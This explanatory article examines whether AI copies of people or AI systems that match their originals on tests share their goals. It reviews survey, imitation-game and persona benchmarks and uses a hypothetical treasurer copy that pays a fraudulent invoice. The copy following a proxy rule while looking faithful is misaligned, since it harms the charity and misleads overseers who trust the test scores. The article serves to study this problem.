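# Persona fidelity: whether an AI copy that behaves like its original can be trusted to act as that original in new situations

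## What it means for a copy to act as its original

Persona fidelity is how closely an AI copy behaves like its original, the particular person or other AI system it was made to imitate. Market researchers build copies of survey respondents and put new questions to them. Chess researchers have built copies of individual players that an opponent could practise against. Someone might also want a copy of herself to answer her e-mail, or a cheaper copy of an expensive AI system. In nearly all of these uses, the copy is useful because it will face situations its original has not yet faced, which is also where its behaviour is hardest to check.

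In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) call such a system a "mimetic model" and define it as an algorithm trained on data from a specific individual in some domain and designed to predict and simulate what that individual would do in new situations from the same domain. They compare it to a legal proxy or the holder of a power of attorney, whose decisions are meant to represent another person's intent. New situations vary in how unfamiliar they are. A chess position that has never occurred before, for example, may still be the sort the player gets into every week.

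Dialogue researchers use "persona fidelity" somewhat differently. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) proposes scoring a reply by whether its language agrees with a given persona, contradicts it or does neither. A reply can pass that test, or convince readers, and still differ from what the real person would have said. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models* describes a chatbot that imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett so well that readers, picking his real answer from among four invented ones, got 1.2 out of five right on average, while experts on his work got about half right. This is good evidence about style but much weaker evidence about whether Dennett would have stood by the invented answers. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026), a preprint by a developer of personalisation software, makes a similar distinction between keeping a persona consistent and carrying a person's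 patterns of judgement into situations the system has never seen.

### How developers make copies

The quickest method is prompting. Without changing the model itself, the developer gives a general language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) an interview, a profile or old survey answers, and instructs it to respond as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 Americans. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, did it with the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey with more than 900 answers per respondent from 2023 alone. A digital twin is a copy of one real person made from that person's own answers or writings. Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that every digital twin is lossy, because no set of inputs captures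 a whole person. The aim is to come close enough to be useful, and how close that is depends on the use, since an executor of a will needs a more accurate copy than a market researcher does.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen material, which adjusts the numerical weights it uses to compute its output. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, on transcripts of a person's conversations, marked with the timing and rhythm of speech. Other groups fine-tune a model on many people's responses and then give it one person's record. McIlroy-Young and colleagues based their definition on training. Bukingolts (2025), in *Mimetic AI Systems*, widened it to include systems that adapt to examples at run time, since a current model can imitate someone who never appeared in its training data.

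Imitation learning is the more general method, common in robotics, and much of the theory comes from it. A system learns to reproduce the actions of a demonstrator, usually called the expert, from a record of states and the actions the expert took in them. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as ordinary curve-fitting, in which one collects demonstrations, chooses a model, and adjusts the model until its actions differ as little as possible from the expert's. The procedure does not explicitly model what the expert was trying to achieve.

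When the original is itself an AI system, developers can use distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the example of a car at a crossroads to contrast this with imitation learning. An imitation learner is shown only that the expert turned right, while a student in distillation is shown the probabilities the teacher gave each option, such as 80 per cent for right and 20 per cent for left. The student can therefore learn where the teacher was nearly undecided, which a record of choices would not show, but only for situations in the training material.

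Brain emulation, which remains hypothetical for human beings, would copy the mechanism that produces the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by implementing the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The report argues that such a model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions but will probably fail in novel scenarios, and that it will most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits. This argument is based on how little a diary reveals about the writer's brain, not on experimental results.

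Even a fly has not yet been copied to that standard. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that in March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have completely emulated a fruit fly's brain in a simulated body. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) discussed a later wave of virtual-fly demonstrations and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strengths, their delays or much of the cells' electrical behaviour. In one popular demonstration, a virtual fly played a rhythm game, but the demonstration's maker said that the fly was overtrained on a single music track and did not generalise to others. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay whose author spent a year researching the subject, estimates that a human brain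 running on a computer is a few decades away.

### Situations, policies and goals

A situation is whatever the copy or the original faces when it has to act, such as a chess position, a survey question, or an invoice with its covering e-mail. A distribution of situations specifies which ones occur and how often. A new case is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the material the developers used to build or test the copy. It is out-of-distribution if cases of its kind were absent from that material or very rare in it. The same case can therefore be out-of-distribution for one copy and not for another, as an embezzlement would be for a copy built from a small charity's ledgers but not for one built from a fraud investigator's files.

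A policy assigns to every possible situation an action, or a probability for each available action. Nobody needs to be able to state it, and most of it never shows, because it covers situations that never arise. Write $\pi_o$ for the original's policy, $\pi_c$ for the copy's, and $D$ for some distribution of situations. The behavioural match between them on $D$ is

$$M(D) = \Pr_{s \sim D}\left[\pi_c(s) = \pi_o(s)\right],$$

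the chance that the two act alike in a situation picked at random from $D$. Where answers lie on a scale, testers often give partial credit. Kinzinger and Hartmann give a copy 0.833 for answering 6 where its original answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, since it missed by one step out of a possible six.

A single accuracy figure omits the distribution $D$ it was measured on, and the same copy can score close to 1 on one distribution and 0 on another. A copy can also score well on average without capturing much about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) had language models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the people who had written collections of Facebook posts. Giving the models a person's posts did not consistently improve their answers. The models did better on people near the middle of each trait, and for people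 at the extremes they often stayed close to central values. A model that gives an average person's answers will therefore look like a good copy of someone with an average temperament.

A goal is a ranking of outcomes that guides choice: the agent picks the action it expects to lead to the outcomes it ranks higher. Machine-learning researchers usually write it as a reward function. To attribute a goal to a copy is to claim that its choices keep tending towards the same outcomes when circumstances change, and implies nothing about whether it feels anything. Goal correspondence holds when the copy pursues what its original pursues. A goal does not fix a policy on its own. For an agent that reasons perfectly,

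$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} \; \mathbb{E}\left[u(\text{outcome}) \mid a, I(s)\right],$$

where $u$ is the goal, $A(s)$ the set of actions open to the agent and $I(s)$ the information it has. Real agents also fall short of the maximum.

### The treasurer's copy

In a hypothetical charity, the treasurer has approved or refused 5,000 routine payments, such as rent, salaries and grants. The charity has an AI copy of the treasurer built from those records. The treasurer's rule is to approve whatever the board would endorse, but approving whatever carries the right signature would have produced the same 5,000 decisions. The directors have always signed honestly and carefully, so a payment carried the right signature exactly when the board would have endorsed it.

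Suppose the developers build the copy from 4,000 of the decisions, keep back 1,000 for testing, and find that the copy agrees with the treasurer on all 1,000. This result gives no reason to think the copy follows one rule rather than the other, because a copy following either would have agreed on every decision. Another 50,000 payments of the same kind would not help distinguish the two rules.

Suppose a charity's director signs a fraudulent £40,000 payment to a consultancy she secretly owns. The board would not endorse it, and the treasurer, who has heard about the consultancy, refuses to pay. A copy of the treasurer that approves any payment a director has signed would pay it, and the charity would lose the £40,000. If a payment like this comes along once in 20,000, the copy still matches the treasurer on 99.995 per cent of the payments it handles.

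Research on imitation learning describes both parts of this problem. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, notes that many different reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour, so a record of actions does not by itself reveal the goal. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that an imitator can predict the expert very well in its training domain and still be brittle elsewhere, because it relies on correlations that need not persist. The link between signature and endorsement is such a correlation, and it held as long as the directors were honest. The copy might also be following neither of the two rules. It might be approving familiar suppliers at familiar amounts, or following some mixture that nobody has named. A tester who thought of the crooked director could and should try that case on the copy, but this would not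 cover the cases that no tester thinks of.

### Three claims about a copy

People who call a copy faithful may mean any of the following:

1. It matches its original on the situations in the test.
2. It matches its original on all the situations it will meet.
3. It has the same goals as its original.

A test directly supports the claim that a copy matches its original in the tested situations. But a user needs the copy to match in every situation it will meet in use, and these are hard to predict, partly because the copy helps to create them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how an imitator's small deviations carry it into states that its expert rarely or never visited, where it has little to guide it and deviates further. In robotics, a slightly misaligned grasp is enough to start this process, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that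 low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation, which depends on whether the demonstrations covered the states the robot encounters. The treasurer's copy could go wrong in the same way. If it once approves a vague invoice that she would have queried, next month's invoices may well be vaguer, and her records contain nothing like them.

Goal correspondence is attractive because it would cover the untested cases, and nobody can list every future payment. If the copy really does aim at what the board would endorse, the right answer about the crooked director follows from that aim, even if none of the 5,000 examples involves fraud. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make the general point about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that tries to recover the expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. They say that learning why the expert acts should carry over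 better to a new environment or task than behaviour cloning, which learns only how the expert acts.

Copying the treasurer's goal exactly would still not be enough. She refused the £40,000 because she had heard who owned the consultancy. A copy that sees only the invoice, the budget line and the signature has no reason to refuse, and pays. Another copy may have the ownership record in its files but fail to make the connection. A copy may also have different options. The treasurer can ring the chair of the board and wait a week, while the copy can only approve or refuse the payment by a deadline. A copy can also face opponents its original never had. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a mimetic model can rehearse against it until they find an approach that works, and a fraudster could do this with the treasurer's copy before sending an invoice. In the formula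 above, $u$ is the same in all these cases, but the policies differ because of $I(s)$, the reasoning, or $A(s)$ and the kinds of situation that arise.

A copy also doesn't strictly need its original's goals to behave the same way. If the charity's directors stay honest, the copy that goes by signatures may match the treasurer for as long as anyone uses it. The claim about goals is therefore a different kind of claim from the one about behaviour, not just a stronger version of it, and it needs its own evidence. It matters mainly as a reason to believe that the match will hold in situations nobody has tried. The 5,000 decisions cannot supply that evidence because they fit both rules, and researchers dispute whether training a system to imitate someone tends to give it that person's goals.

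McIlroy-Young and colleagues observe that when a model is accurate wherever users can check it against the target's actual responses, users typically assume that its other outputs reflect the target too, including those that nobody can check. This assumption is sometimes justified. The question is what evidence, if any, would justify inferring that a copy that matches its original in tested situations will also match it in the situations it will actually meet, especially rare ones where a mistake would be serious.

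## How copies of people are tested

Researchers test copies of people in three main ways. They hold back some of a person's answers and check whether the copy gives the same ones, ask judges to tell the copy from the person, or write a character description and check that the copy's replies fit it. Only the first test measures behavioural match, $M(D)$, and it produces most of the accuracy figures quoted for digital twins.

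### Held-out answers

A held-out test needs material from a person to build the copy and separate answers from the same person to check it against. Park and colleagues collected both from 1,052 Americans in the summer of 2024. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked 99 scripted questions, starting with the story of the person's life, and added about 80 follow-ups. The script came from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, so the team could not tailor the interview to the test. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

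The repeat matters because people are inconsistent. On the 150 survey questions that counted, participants chose the same option the second time only 79.5 per cent of the time. It would be unfair to mark a copy down for missing answers that the person would not have repeated, so Park and colleagues proposed dividing one rate by the other:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{how often the copy agrees with the person}}{\text{how often the person agrees with themselves}}$$

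The denominator of this fraction is the retest ceiling, so a score of 1 means that the copy predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier would.

The headline figure has changed with each version of the paper. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief about the first version, gives 85 per cent for copies built from the interviews. A revision removed 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something in the interview, and the figure fell to 83 per cent, with 86 per cent for copies that had both the interview and the person's other survey answers. Those copies ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For the latest version, Park and colleagues reran everything on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. Copies with both sources now agree with their originals on 72.8 per cent of questions, which, divided by 79.5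 per cent, gives a headline figure of about 92 per cent.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the ratio raises every result. A method that ignored the individual and always predicted the sample's most common answer to each question would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, which the same formula converts to a score of 75 per cent.

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person (%) | Divided by the retest ceiling (%) | Share of the way from the most common answer to the ceiling (%) |
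|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3 | 75 | 0 |
| Copy given age, gender, race and politics | 60.4 | 76 | 5 |
| Copy given the interview | 69.4 | 87 | 50 |
| Copy given interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 92 | 67 |
| The person, two weeks apart | 79.5 | 100 | 100 |

The last column is more informative. Knowing the individual could add about 20 percentage points, and the best-informed copies gained two-thirds of that, which is a real achievement. A copy that knows only someone's demographics gains almost nothing, regardless of its normalised accuracy. Park and colleagues now give the raw rates in their main text and have moved the ratio to a supplementary table, which makes this difference easier to see.

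Another test, covering 200 participants, examined whether each copy resembled its own original or just people in general by also comparing it with a simulation that had no information about the person. The demographic copies agreed with this generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with their originals only 61 per cent. Copies with interview and survey answers resembled their originals more closely, at least on survey questions, agreeing with them 73 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 per cent.

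The main scores compare the copies with participants' first-round answers, which were given at the same stage of the study as the interview and survey answers that went into the copies. The ceiling compares participants' answers two weeks apart, so it is fairer to score the copies against the second round. When Park and colleagues did this with the best-informed copies, agreement fell to 70.7 per cent, or 89 per cent of the ceiling.

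A copy can also score above the ceiling. Suppose a woman says yes to some question nine times out of ten, more or less at random. Two of her answers will agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A copy that always says yes will agree with her 90 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is $0.90/0.82$, or about 1.10, because it is more consistent than she is. In this study, the interview copies repeated 96 per cent of their survey answers on a second run, while the 200 people they copied repeated 80 per cent. This consistency helps a copy predict survey answers, but it is still a difference in policy between the copy and the original, and a copy that never wavers doesn't show which questions its original finds hard.

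Ordinary statistics does about as well as the copies, given enough data. Park and colleagues trained a conventional classifier for each survey question, using the person's other answers and roughly 840 other participants' answers to that same question. These classifiers scored 72.6 per cent, level with the best copies. A classifier can't be trained this way for a question that nobody has answered yet, whereas the copies can produce an answer to any question. This comparison doesn't show how good those answers are for new kinds of question.

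### Choices with money on them

The copies did far worse on the economic games. In the dictator game, a participant decides how much of a sum to give to somebody else; the other games test trust, cooperation and contributions to a common pot. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far off each prediction was. Copies given the two-hour life-story interview were off by 0.28 on average, and copies given both sources by 0.29. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone was also off by 0.28, so the interview did not improve on that simple prediction on this measure. The participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

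A measure that asks which participants give more than others finds a faint signal. Within each game, the correlation between the copies' choices and the originals' averaged 0.11, against 0.44 between the originals' own two rounds. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two sets of choices, and 0 no linear relationship.)

The earlier version of the paper reported a much higher figure for the games, a normalised correlation of 0.66. It came from correlating each person's five choices with their copy's. As Park and colleagues now explain, a copy can score well on this measure mostly by knowing which games tend to bring out larger amounts, which is knowledge about the games rather than the person. The same problem affects the personality results. When each person's five trait scores are correlated with their copy's, interview copies reach 0.83, against a retest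 figure of 0.95. When people are compared with one another on a given trait, the figures are 0.56 and 0.86. Both pairs are legitimate statistics, but the lower pair is the one that bears on whether the copy knows the individual.

The copies did badly in the games because they leaned too far towards whatever choice earned the most money, and richer information about the person did not reduce this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is involved. They also fine-tuned a smaller model on the participants' own responses, including their game choices. This model lowered the average error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so it captured less of how individuals differed.

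The five psychology experiments were designed to compare groups of participants who had seen different materials, so they provide little evidence about individual copies. The copies given the most information exaggerated the differences between groups by a median factor of about five.

Three members of the team, Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, have since co-founded Simile, a company that builds simulations of human behaviour. The team collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed. The connection is worth knowing about, but it doesn't seem to have led the team to hide bad results, since the latest version discusses those from the games unusually openly.

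Other researchers can run held-out tests without recruiting a thousand people for interviews by using Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia and colleagues published in 2025. It holds the answers of more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions each. A researcher can hide some of a person's answers, build a digital twin from the rest and compare the twin's answers with the hidden ones. According to *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), Toubia and colleagues made their twins by putting the raw text of a person's survey into a language model's prompt. Surveys seem to work about as well as interviews for predicting survey answers, since Park and colleagues' survey-only copies scored 69.3 per cent and their interview copies 69.4 per cent. However, when Peng and colleagues tested twins of this kind in 19 further studies, the twins matched their originals only weakly.

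The great strength of held-out tests is that they compare the copy's answers with ones the original actually gave. But they capture little beyond the answer itself. The options are fixed in advance, nobody asks for reasons, and neither the person nor the copy can look anything up or postpone the decision. The charity treasurer's most useful act might be to call the chair of the board, but a multiple-choice test can't record that response.

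### Judges who try to tell the copy from the person

Judges can assess free conversation, which no answer key covers, but their verdicts are hard to interpret. The results depend partly on who is judging. When asked to tell Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a machine imitating him, ordinary readers did barely better than the one in five expected from blind guessing, while experts on his work did much better. Even the experts' errors are ambiguous. A machine's answer that fooled them may have been something Dennett would happily have said, or the experts may have had only a loose idea of his views, and the score doesn't separate these possibilities.

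Later tests therefore use judges who know the original personally. In IMPersona, which Wellyanto and colleagues summarise, researchers gave a model one person's message history and asked that person's acquaintances, who each chatted with one partner, whether that partner was human. The best system, which combined fine-tuning with a layered memory of the person's messages, was judged human 44.4 per cent of the time. Since the judges were looking for a machine, this measures whether the copy passes as human to people who know the original. In the Individual Turing Test, from the same summary, acquaintances ranked candidate replies by how plausibly each came from a volunteer whose private messages covered a decade. Current methods failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Fine-tuning was better at reproducing the volunteer's everyday chat style, while methods that looked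 up old messages were better at reproducing opinions and preferences, so a copy can evidently match a person's style but not their views, or the reverse.

Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game measures how well a human impostor does, which the other two designs do not. An interrogator chats by text with two unnamed players at once: the target, whom the interrogator knows, and an impersonator trying to pass as the target. After at most ten minutes, the interrogator says which is which. The players must discuss an assigned problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and anyone who asks off-topic personal questions loses that round's prize of up to $10.

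Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game with people only, in ten groups of three who knew each other well. Interrogators found the real target in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from a coin toss. Those who guessed wrong were still 72 per cent confident on average. If friends can barely tell one another from impostors over ten minutes of text, fooling them in this kind of test is weak evidence that a machine copies a person well.

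For the machine version, the paper's lead author served as the original. He collected 434,085 messages, about 39 per cent of them his own, from 4,637 conversations between 2013 and 2024. He also took a 120-item personality test, described his writing style and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography. The system gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model now out of service, his test results, style description and autobiography, along with the 50 stretches of old messages most similar to the current chat. Ten pairs of friends who had known him for between two and thirteen years then played without knowing that a machine was involved.

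In one round, the machine played the author while a friend tried to impersonate him, and the interrogator picked the machine as the real man in 7 of 10 games. In another, the machine played against the author himself, and interrogators picked the author in 13 of 20. Wellyanto and colleagues say that neither result differs from chance, and offer as a hypothesis that the machine is more convincing than the author's friends but less convincing than the author. The samples are much too small to show this. The 95 per cent interval for the 13 out of 20 runs from 43 to 82 per cent, so the author's friends may be unable to tell the machine from him, or they may usually catch it. The author also had to keep up two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself.

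The interviews after the games are more useful than the scores. Interrogators in the all-human groups mostly relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of diligence or sociability, and rarely mentioned the target's values and preferences. Five of the seven people who chose the machine over the author said they had relied on style. When people detected the machine, it had often overdone the style, for example by using the same slangy greeting three times in a chat or too many laughing emojis. But some of the author's friends noticed differences closer to conduct than style. One had called the other players incompetent and got no reaction, when the real man would have pushed back. Another said the author would have been more proactive about the problem. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may be partly because the prompt included an instruction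 to stay on topic.

A failure to push back would matter in the treasurer's copy, and a judge who relies on emojis would miss it. A copy that wrote exactly like her, down to the dry sign-off, could pass this test and still pay any signed invoice.

### Staying in character

Benchmarks of persona consistency compare a model with a written description instead of an original person. Researchers describe a character, such as a retired teacher with strong opinions or simply someone high in agreeableness, tell a model to play it, and grade how well its replies fit. In PersonaGym, an early benchmark of this type, the model answers questions in settings chosen to suit the character, and other language models grade the replies against a rubric. Shin and colleagues (2025) argued for grading long replies roughly sentence by sentence, because one overall score can hide a sentence that is out of character.

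The graders are themselves a weak point, since a language model acting as judge tends to reward replies that are fluent and helpful even when they are out of character. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* describes a method called PRISM that is meant to correct for this. The evaluating model considers three aspects of a reply separately: what the speaker is trying to do, how they treat the other person, and how they use language. For each aspect it chooses between labels written for that persona. If the persona is highly agreeable, the labels for treatment of the other person are warm and accommodating, too bland to tell, and blunt. The final score is

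$$S = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(q_{\text{task}} + q_{\text{stance}} + q_{\text{style}}\right),$$

where each $q$ is the probability the evaluating model gives to the label that fits the persona.

PRISM was tested on dialogues in which the reply was known to fit its persona, and on mismatched versions of them. The easy mismatches paired a reply with the opposite persona, such as an agreeable reply with a disagreeable character. In the hard ones, the reply or the persona came from a different trait, so a judge had to tell agreeable talk from, say, extraverted talk. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, gave the fitting reply a higher overall mark than the mismatched one about 99 per cent of the time on the easy set and 78 per cent on the hard set. Guessing would get 50 per cent. PRISM raised the score of Qwen2.5, a much smaller open model, from 86 to 96 per cent on the easy set and from 69 to 76 per cent on the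 hard one. Even the stronger judge had trouble with fairly coarse differences in personality, and two real people can differ in far subtler ways.

Even with better judges, rating how well a copy stays in character would not test whether it makes the same decisions as the original. Suppose a charity's treasurer is described as careful, courteous and loyal to the board. A model playing her could approve or refuse a £40,000 payment in a careful, courteous note that mentions the board. Either reply would be in character and get high marks, but only one is what she would do. An accurate prediction can also score badly, because people sometimes act out of character, often when something important has happened. If the real treasurer discovered fraud, she might write something furious, and a copy that correctly predicted this would lose marks for being discourteous.

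This kind of test has no $\pi_o$ from the formula for behavioural match, only a description that many different policies would satisfy. That is fine for a game character, who exists only as a description. For a copy of a real person, the test can reveal that the copy is plainly broken, but a high score is no evidence that it would decide as the person would.

### Familiar material and small stakes

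With all three designs, researchers mostly test copies on things that resemble what went into them. Park and colleagues took more care than most, screening all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for duplicates. Even so, by their own count, the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining survey questions and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. Copies with survey answers had more closely related material to work from. To predict someone's view of sex before marriage, such a copy could look at the same person's answer about sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. A good copy should use such answers, because a person's views are connected, but the resulting score describes how well it handles questions similar to those in its source material. Park and colleagues similarly advise against paying for an interview about fashion if the copy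 will have to answer questions about exercise.

In the Personal Imitation Game, the interrogators were mostly judging how the author chats, and the copy had an archive of eleven years of the author's messages to draw on. This helped even when a question covered a topic unlikely to appear in those messages, such as elephants on skyscrapers. Persona benchmarks stay closest to the material the copy is built from, since the description that defines the character is also the standard for grading it.

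The tests also involve low stakes. Survey answers have no consequences for the participant. A round of the Personal Imitation Game was worth at most $10, as was the whole bonus in Park and colleagues' games, where the copies did no better than the sample average. The copies may have failed there because the choices had consequences, because dividing money is unlike anything in a life-story interview, or because language models tend to play games in a fixed way. The games differ from the survey in all these respects at once, so the study cannot separate the explanations. Even $10 is far less than what is at stake in a decision that could lose someone a job or a charity £40,000.

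## What happens when the questions are unlike the source material

The most direct way to test whether a digital twin copes with new questions is to ask both the twin and the person it copies, then compare their answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. Between April and June 2025 they ran 19 new studies on subjects including hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of false news, and they registered in advance the 164 outcomes they would compare. Each twin was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

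The twins' average accuracy was 74.8 per cent, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Toubia and colleagues had reported about 72 per cent for held-out answers within the original dataset, so the twins seem to be no less accurate on the new material, although the two sets of questions differ. But simpler methods show that it is very easy to score well on this measure.

| What the method knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
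|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (GPT-4.1 alone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, which is indistinguishable from chance. It helped more with the correlation, which compares people with one another, but 0.197 is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. (GPT-4.1 alone scores above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.)

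Copies can get better at ranking people without predicting any one person's answers more accurately. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Copies with only demographics might answer 3 for both, and copies with the full record might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but the copies with the full record put the two people in the right order. That's useful to a company deciding which customers to approach first. It's less useful to the charity with a copy of its treasurer, because the charity needs to know whether she would approve a particular payment, not whether she is stricter than other treasurers.

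To find out how much of the shortfall comes from the source material and how much from the language model, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method, on people's answers to the new questions. For each of 106 outcomes, it learned from up to 650 participants how their earlier answers related to the new one, then predicted everyone else's answers. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins were given no one's answers to the new questions, but they matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of XGBoost trained on about 75.

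These results are fairly impressive for the language model, which replaced a good deal of fieldwork, but discouraging about the source material. Participants spent nearly two and a half hours answering those 500 questions, and their answers were still little help in predicting how they would respond to new ones. This must be partly because people are inconsistent, which limits any method. A better method might also extract more from the answers than XGBoost did, but switching to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models did not help much. The best correlation Peng and colleagues got from any configuration was 0.232.

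### How the twins went wrong

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the patterns are more tentative than the headline scores, but they found five:

- **Too little variety.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were on average 0.175 away from what GPT-4.1 answered with no information about anyone, and 0.252 away from their own originals.
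- **Reliance on demographics.** The twins were closer still, at 0.132, to copies that knew only the 14 demographic facts. Some of this is unavoidable, since both kinds of copy share a model and those same facts.
- **Uneven accuracy.** The twins did better for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- **A slant in their opinions.** They expressed more trust in other people than their originals did, more willingness to pay taxes for health care, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms.
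- **Too much knowledge and rationality.** On factual questions, the twins tended to know everything. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular.

An AI copy of a treasurer that is slightly more trusting than she is will agree with her about paying rent and salaries. But if a director submits an odd invoice, the copy might approve it when she would question it.

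People tend to stick with whatever option is already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think this is probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the well-known experiment. If so, a test made up of famous experiments can measure how well a copy remembers psychology papers, and its score will be a poor guide to how the copy would behave in experiments nobody has written up.

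Users also can't rely on intuition to spot these errors. When 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, forecast the results of five of the experiments, the average effect among humans fell within the confidence interval of their forecasts in all five, but the effect among twins fell outside it in three.

### Low average error and unusual people

Di Cursi and colleagues used GPT-4 and three much smaller open language models to create copies of 125 Facebook users, based on roughly 870 words of each person's posts. The copies then filled in a personality questionnaire. On openness, scored from 1 to 5, the small model Gemma's estimates were off by an average of 0.49 when it had people's posts and 0.47 when it had none.

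Both figures beat the study's main baseline, a random draw from the scores of a large population, which missed by 0.68. But that baseline is easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average errors are

$$\text{always guess the mean: } \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma, \qquad \text{draw at random: } 2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13\,\sigma.$$

Giving everyone the same middling score therefore reduces error by 29 per cent compared with a random draw, while Gemma reduced it by 28 per cent when given people's posts.

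The posts reduced GPT-4's error on openness from 0.58 to 0.50. But when Di Cursi and colleagues split the sample by real scores, the error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that treats everyone as open-minded will do well on average even though it misjudges the people who aren't. GPT-4 did better on agreeableness, where the posts helped even with the least agreeable quarter.

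Inferring character from posts was only part of the models' difficulty. In another experiment, Di Cursi and colleagues told each model a person's five trait scores and asked it to fill in the questionnaire accordingly. GPT-4 stayed faithful to extreme scores on extraversion and neuroticism, but the smaller models often drifted towards ordinary answers, even though the scores were in the prompt.

All four models are old, and each outer quarter contains only about 31 people, so we can infer little from the exact errors about how a 2026 model would perform. The method is still worth keeping. A charity might value its treasurer because she is more suspicious than most people, and an average over many treasurers would not show that her copy is less suspicious than she is.

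### Getting the group right and the individuals wrong

Copies can also reproduce the overall result of an experiment without predicting how any individual responded. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined 12 classic experiments in Twin-2K-500, each comparing two groups who saw different versions of a task. They used the twins released with the dataset, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini and had not been given their originals' answers to that task.

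If one version of a task pushes everybody's answers up, people and twins will both score higher in that group, and this alone produces a correlation between them. Wang and colleagues removed it by subtracting each group's average:

$$\rho_T = \operatorname{Corr}\left(Y - E[Y \mid T],\; \hat{Y} - E[\hat{Y} \mid T]\right),$$

where $Y$ is the person's answer, $\hat{Y}$ the twin's, and $T$ the version they saw. What remains is whether the twin can tell who will answer unusually for their group.

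The twins mostly failed this test. In the framing experiment, changing the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. The overall effects were similar, but $\rho_T$ was only 0.003. Across the experiments, the median $\rho_T$ was 0.028. The highest value, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the twins' overall effect went in the wrong direction, so neither matching the overall effect nor a high $\rho_T$ reliably indicates the other.

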